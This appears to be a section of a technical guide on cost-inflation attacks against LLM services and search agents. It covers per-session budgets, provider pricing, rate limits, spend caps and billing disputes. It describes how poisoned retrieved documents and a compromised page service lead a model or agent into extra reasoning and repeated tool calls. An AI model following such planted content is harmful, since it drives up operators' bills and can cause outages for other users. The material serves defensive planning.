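In the earlier example, an agent searches for a report and a compromised document service always offers it another page. Suppose each page has 7,000 tokens, the first prompt has 2,000, the model writes 300 tokens per search, and prices are the same as before. If the agent made 20 calls and the host kept every page in the prompt, the session would cost about $2.80.

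Now suppose the host sets these limits:

- It keeps at most 1,500 tokens of each page.
- The model can write at most 1,000 tokens per call.
- The session can cost at most 10 cents, and the host holds back 3 of those for a final answer.

The host reserves the cost of the input plus the longest possible output before every call:

| Call | Input tokens | Reserved | Actual cost | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
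| First search | 2,000 | 1.4 cents | 0.7 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Second search | 3,500 | 1.7 cents | 1.0 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Third search | 5,000 | 2.0 cents | 1.3 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Fourth search | 6,500 | 2.3 cents | 1.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Final answer | 8,000 | 2.6 cents | 2.1 cents | 6.7 cents |

The host would have to reserve 2.6 cents for a fifth search, bringing the total to 7.2 cents, more than the 7 cents available for searching. It therefore turns off the search tool and asks the model to answer from what it has. The model writes 500 tokens, perhaps explaining that it couldn't find the report, and the session ends at 6.7 cents.

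The order of the checks matters because D2 at its moderate setting would have ended this session after the first page, since 7,000 tokens is more than three times the length of the first prompt. Shortening the page first keeps the session going, which is useful if the page is long but harmless. However, if the host keeps only the first 1,500 tokens, the agent will miss anything after them, so the host should instead keep the passage that best matches the query.

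A normal session with three calls and 1,000-token results would cost 2.7 cents, so the attack still adds 4 cents. A genuine search that needed a fifth page would also stop early. The host could tell the user how many pages the agent had read and offer to continue with a new budget. The user should decide whether to continue, because a planted page could cause the model to request more.

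## Billing, quotas and rate limits

The limits in the last section cap the cost of one request. Billing terms determine who pays it, and account limits determine whether an attack raises the bill, causes errors for other users, or does both.

### Who pays

On a free or flat-rate service, users pay nothing extra for an inflated answer, so they have little reason to complain. If the operator rents its model through a metered API, it pays the provider for every extra token.

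An operator with its own GPUs pays for them whether or not they are busy, so an attack first appears as longer waits and raises spending only if the operator adds hardware. Capacity reserved from a provider is similar. IT Brief UK reports that Google Cloud keeps charging fixed commitment fees even after a spending cap has stopped other usage.

A company that resells a RAG system to tenants pays the extra cost of an attack if it charges them a flat fee. If it passes on token charges, the tenants pay. With a 20% markup, the reseller would earn an extra 1.3 cents on each inflated query in the worked example, so it has little financial reason to look for the cause. If tenants share a document collection, one tenant's upload can raise another's bill.

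### Who can see the reasoning tokens

The operator can usually count reasoning tokens but can't always read them. Google Cloud reports the count for each request in the response metadata. According to Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI's API doesn't expose the reasoning. An operator might therefore see that a simple question used 7,000 reasoning tokens, but not that the model was working on a Sudoku. An operator that runs an open model can read all of the reasoning.

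Users normally don't see the count or the charge, and tenants see only what the reseller reports. Even operators may not be able to see the change on their own invoices. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, customers who buy Claude through Anthropic's platform on Amazon's cloud get a single line on the Amazon bill, and the breakdown is in Anthropic's console.

### Prices in late 2026

The table gives standard prices per million tokens, taken from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the Anthropic and Google Cloud price lists. The Gemini 3.8 Flash prices are valid through December 2026. The last two columns apply each price to the earlier example, in which an attack raises output from 850 to 7,400 tokens.

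| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Normal query | Inflated query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | 9.8 cents | 36 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | 9.8 cents | 36 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 4.9 cents | 18 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | 4.9 cents | 18 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | 2.45 cents | 9 cents |
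| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | 2.45 cents | 9 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 | 0.9 cents | 3.4 cents |

In all seven rows, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so the inflated query costs 3.7 times as much as the normal one. The added cost in dollars is about ten times as high on the most expensive models as on the cheapest. These figures hold only if every model uses the same number of tokens, which the earlier tests suggest is unlikely.

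Price increases alone can make an attack more expensive for the operator. A promotion that halved the price of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon ended on November 30, so a document that cost an operator $100 a day in November would cost $200 a day in December. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash in January 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic charge a separate fee of $10 per 1,000 web searches, and Google charges $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free searches each month. A single request to Gemini can trigger several searches, each of which counts. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge for the text that a search returns, and Anthropic counts that text as input again in later turns. Google Cloud doesn't charge for the input tokens that its own search adds, so an attacker who pads a page would add less to the operator's bill there.

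Anthropic charges no separate fee for its tool for loading whole pages, but a 500-kilobyte PDF comes to about 125,000 tokens. Processing it once on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost 50 cents. The operator can limit the size of each page the tool loads.

### A monthly bill

Suppose a service answers a million queries a month at 2.45 cents each, for a normal bill of $24,500. If 2% of the queries retrieve a poisoned document that adds 6.55 cents to the cost of each, the attack adds 20,000 × $0.0655 = $1,310 to the bill, or about 5%. An operator whose traffic grows by a few percent a month could easily mistake this for growth. The average cost per query is a better figure to watch, because the attack raises it from 2.45 to 2.58 cents regardless of traffic volume.

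Attacks on a search agent can cost its operator much more. The earlier agent has a 2,000-token first prompt and 1,000-token results. If it writes 300 tokens per call and each search costs 1 cent, a normal session with three model calls and two searches costs 4.7 cents at GPT-6.2 Sol's prices without caching, or $47,000 per million sessions. An attack that extends a session to ten model calls raises its cost to 25 cents, and extending it to twenty raises the cost to 71 cents.

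| Queries that retrieve the document | Added cost, one inflated answer | Added cost, agent makes 10 calls | Added cost, agent makes 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $66 | $203 | $663 |
| 2% | $1,310 | $4,060 | $13,260 |
| 6% | $3,930 | $12,180 | $39,780 |
| 12% | $7,860 | $24,360 | $79,560 |

The added cost grows in proportion to the share of queries affected, but more than proportionally with the number of calls per query, because each call rereads the earlier results. Caching removes most of the cost of rereading. With OpenAI's cache prices, the attack that reaches 2% of sessions and makes the agent use 20 calls would add about $5,700 instead of $13,260, and search fees would make up 60% of the lower figure. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of extra reasoning, which the provider always charges at the full output price.

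Caching can also conflict with the earlier advice to shorten old results. If the host replaces an early page with a summary, the provider has to reprocess everything after it. The host can avoid this by shortening each result before it first enters the conversation.

### Why request limits miss the attack

Providers limit both how many requests a customer sends and how many tokens those requests use. These are some of the limits per minute in OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits*:

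| Model and tier | Requests | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Astra, Sol and Terra, lowest paid tier | 5,000 | 1 million |
| GPT Astra, Sol and Terra, highest listed tier | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Claude Fable 5.x, lowest standard tier | 4,000 | 500,000 input and 100,000 output |
| Claude Opus 5.5, lowest standard tier | 4,000 | 2 million input and 400,000 output |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest standard tier | 13,000 | 10 million input and 2 million output |

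A million queries a month averages 23 a minute, less than 1% of even the lowest request limit. The attack doesn't raise this rate, because real users send the queries at their usual pace. Per-user request limits don't help either, since each victim may have asked only one question. An attack that adds rounds does make an agent send more requests to the provider, but if 2% of queries led to 20 calls each, the total would still be far below 4,000 a minute.

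Token limits can restrict the attack, but they can also turn it into an outage. In the earlier example of a document service that never runs out of pages, an agent that made 20 calls would read about 1.37 million input tokens. Over a five-minute session, that is 274,000 tokens a minute, so four such sessions at once would exceed OpenAI's lowest paid limit. At a million queries a month with 2% affected, about two of these sessions would be running at any time, or four or five during an hour with twice the usual traffic. OpenAI applies its limits to organizations and projects, not to individual users, so everyone who shares the limit would start to get errors.

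Retries can prolong the outage, because failed requests also count toward OpenAI's limit. The official OpenAI libraries retry automatically, and a host that adds its own retries can multiply them. OpenAI recommends limiting the number of attempts and the total time spent on them.

How a provider counts tokens affects which attacks use up the limit. Anthropic's standard input limits leave out text read from the cache, so the same agent session would count for only about 135,000 input tokens if caching worked throughout. Anthropic counts output as the model writes it. OpenAI counts the larger of the maximum output length and the estimated size of the request. Under that rule, extra reasoning might not use up more of the limit, but extra calls would. An unnecessarily high output cap would also leave less room for other users, even when the model writes little.

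Google also sets spending-based rate limits for its Gemini API. These limits more closely track what a cost attack changes, but a customer who reaches one gets errors, so an attack could still cause an outage.

### Spending caps

OpenAI, Google Cloud and Anthropic now offer caps that stop traffic. OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describe these caps, and Anthropic's are on its rate limits page. An older forum post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, describes OpenAI budgets that only sent alerts, so advice from that time is out of date.

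| Control | What happens at the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification and traffic continues |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail until the next month or until the customer raises the limit |
| Anthropic tier cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000 a month | Requests fail until the next month or until Anthropic raises the cap |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | Requests fail until the next month or until the customer raises the limit |
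| Google Cloud spend cap | Google blocks the chosen service in that project until the next month |

Google also sets a monthly spending cap for each Gemini API billing account. The cap is $250 for the first paid tier, $2,000 for the second and $20,000 to more than $100,000 for the third. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* explains that these caps are separate from the ones customers set for their own projects.

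Spending caps don't take effect immediately. OpenAI warns that spending can slightly exceed a hard limit. A developer complained on Google's forum (*Feature Request*) that project caps took about ten minutes to stop requests, long enough for a runaway program to cost thousands of dollars. This delay matters much less for a poisoned document that affects a small share of ordinary traffic, because a service that spends $40,000 a month spends about $9 in ten minutes.

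A spending cap can do more harm when it works as intended, because reaching it shuts down the service. Suppose the operator with a normal monthly bill of $24,500 sets a hard limit of $27,000. An attack affects 2% of queries and adds 81 cents to each, the average extra cost in the earlier tests of malicious tool results. The monthly total would rise to $40,700. At that rate, $1,357 a day, the service would reach its limit on the twentieth day and be down for the last ten days of the month. If the host also capped each request at 10 cents, the total would be about $26,000 and the service would stay up all month.

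The cap may also stop work unrelated to the attack. According to Google Cloud's *How billing works in Gemini Enterprise*, one project limit can cover a company's Gemini Enterprise app, its agent platform and its coding tools. If a poisoned page caused a customer chatbot to use up the budget, the company's programmers could lose access to their coding tools.

### Separate budgets for tenants and sources

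Giving each tenant its own budget keeps an outage from spreading to other tenants. If a reseller divides the $27,000 limit equally among 20 tenants, each can spend $1,350. If all 20,000 affected queries come from one tenant, that tenant would reach its limit on the third day, but the other 19 would keep working. Adding a cap of 10 cents per request would make that tenant's budget last about half the month, giving the reseller more time to find the document.

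OpenAI lets customers set a spending limit for each project, and Anthropic lets them set one for each workspace, its equivalent of a project. Anthropic doesn't allow a spending limit on the default workspace, so an operator who wants one has to move that traffic to another workspace. Anthropic also offers rate limits for each workspace. In its example, an organization with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others.

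Google Cloud excludes reseller accounts from its spend caps. A company that buys Google's models through a reseller therefore can't rely on those caps and may have to count tokens in its own system.

OpenAI also advises developers to set a usage limit for each user and to block or review anyone who exceeds it. This helps against someone who sends expensive prompts, but in an attack through retrieval, the user who exceeds the limit may only have asked a question that led the system to retrieve the attacker's text. The operator should check what the system retrieved before treating the user as an abuser.

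An operator with only one tenant could divide its budget by source instead. For example, it could send queries that need the open web through one project and queries about its own manuals through another. If a poisoned page used up the web budget, the assistant could still answer from the manuals.

### Security standards and public tools

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes denial of wallet in the 2025 edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, under LLM10, Unbounded Consumption. It recommends rate limits, timeouts and monitoring of resource use. Most of the entry's examples involve someone who sends requests to the model, so an operator who applied it only by limiting callers would still be exposed to poisoned documents.

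MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a matching technique, Cost Harvesting (AML.T0034), which includes sending a service computationally expensive inputs. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency, is closer to describing attacks through retrieval, since it includes time-consuming background tasks among the ways indirect prompt injection can make a system less available.

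Few public tool servers have built-in limits on consumption. In the audit for *Persistent Billable State* described earlier, 17 of 95 projects had a safeguard, and only one of those limited cost. Zhang and colleagues chose the 95 at random from 3,830 public repositories. The share with a safeguard across all 3,830 is probably between 11.5% and 26.8%. An earlier, quicker scan, which usually covered just one file per repository, confirmed safeguards in only 71 of the 3,830 (1.9%) and missed 16 of the 17 that the audit found.

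These numbers don't show how many working systems are unprotected, because an operator may set limits in its host or its deployment configuration, which the audit didn't cover. The researchers reported the problem to Mistral, Groq, LangChain and LlamaIndex, which were still reviewing it when the paper came out.

### Disputed charges

Providers mostly bill according to whether a request succeeded, regardless of who wrote the text that made it expensive. Google Cloud charges only for requests that return a success code, and Anthropic doesn't bill for a web search that fails. A request that returns an inflated answer still succeeds, so neither rule would help the victim.

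Under an exception in effect since November 13, 2026, Google charges for Gemini 4 outputs longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request later times out, as long as the customer can still retrieve the text. Gemini 4 can write up to a million tokens in one response, which would cost $20 at the price for Argon. A host that relies on a timeout to stop long outputs could therefore still have to pay for them, so it should also set a maximum output length.

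An operator that asked its provider for a refund would probably have a weak case unless its contract covered such charges, because the provider did the work and the operator's own system chose the document and sent it to the model. The developer who complained about Google's caps wrote that customers are legally responsible for charges that build up before a cap takes effect, but this is one customer's reading, not a statement of Google's terms. Large customers may be able to negotiate, as Anthropic, for example, offers custom terms to enterprises.

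A tenant may have a stronger case against a reseller that chose the sources, ran the index and could have screened the documents. An operator might recover money from a search supplier whose compromised service caused the charges, if their contract makes the supplier responsible for security failures. A contract can prevent some of these disputes by stating who pays for usage above an agreed limit and how soon each side must report unusual charges.

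Anyone who disputes a charge needs evidence that a particular document caused it. The provider's invoice shows how many tokens the operator used but not which document led the model to use them. The operator can use its logs and the reruns described earlier to link the tokens to the document and estimate how much to claim.
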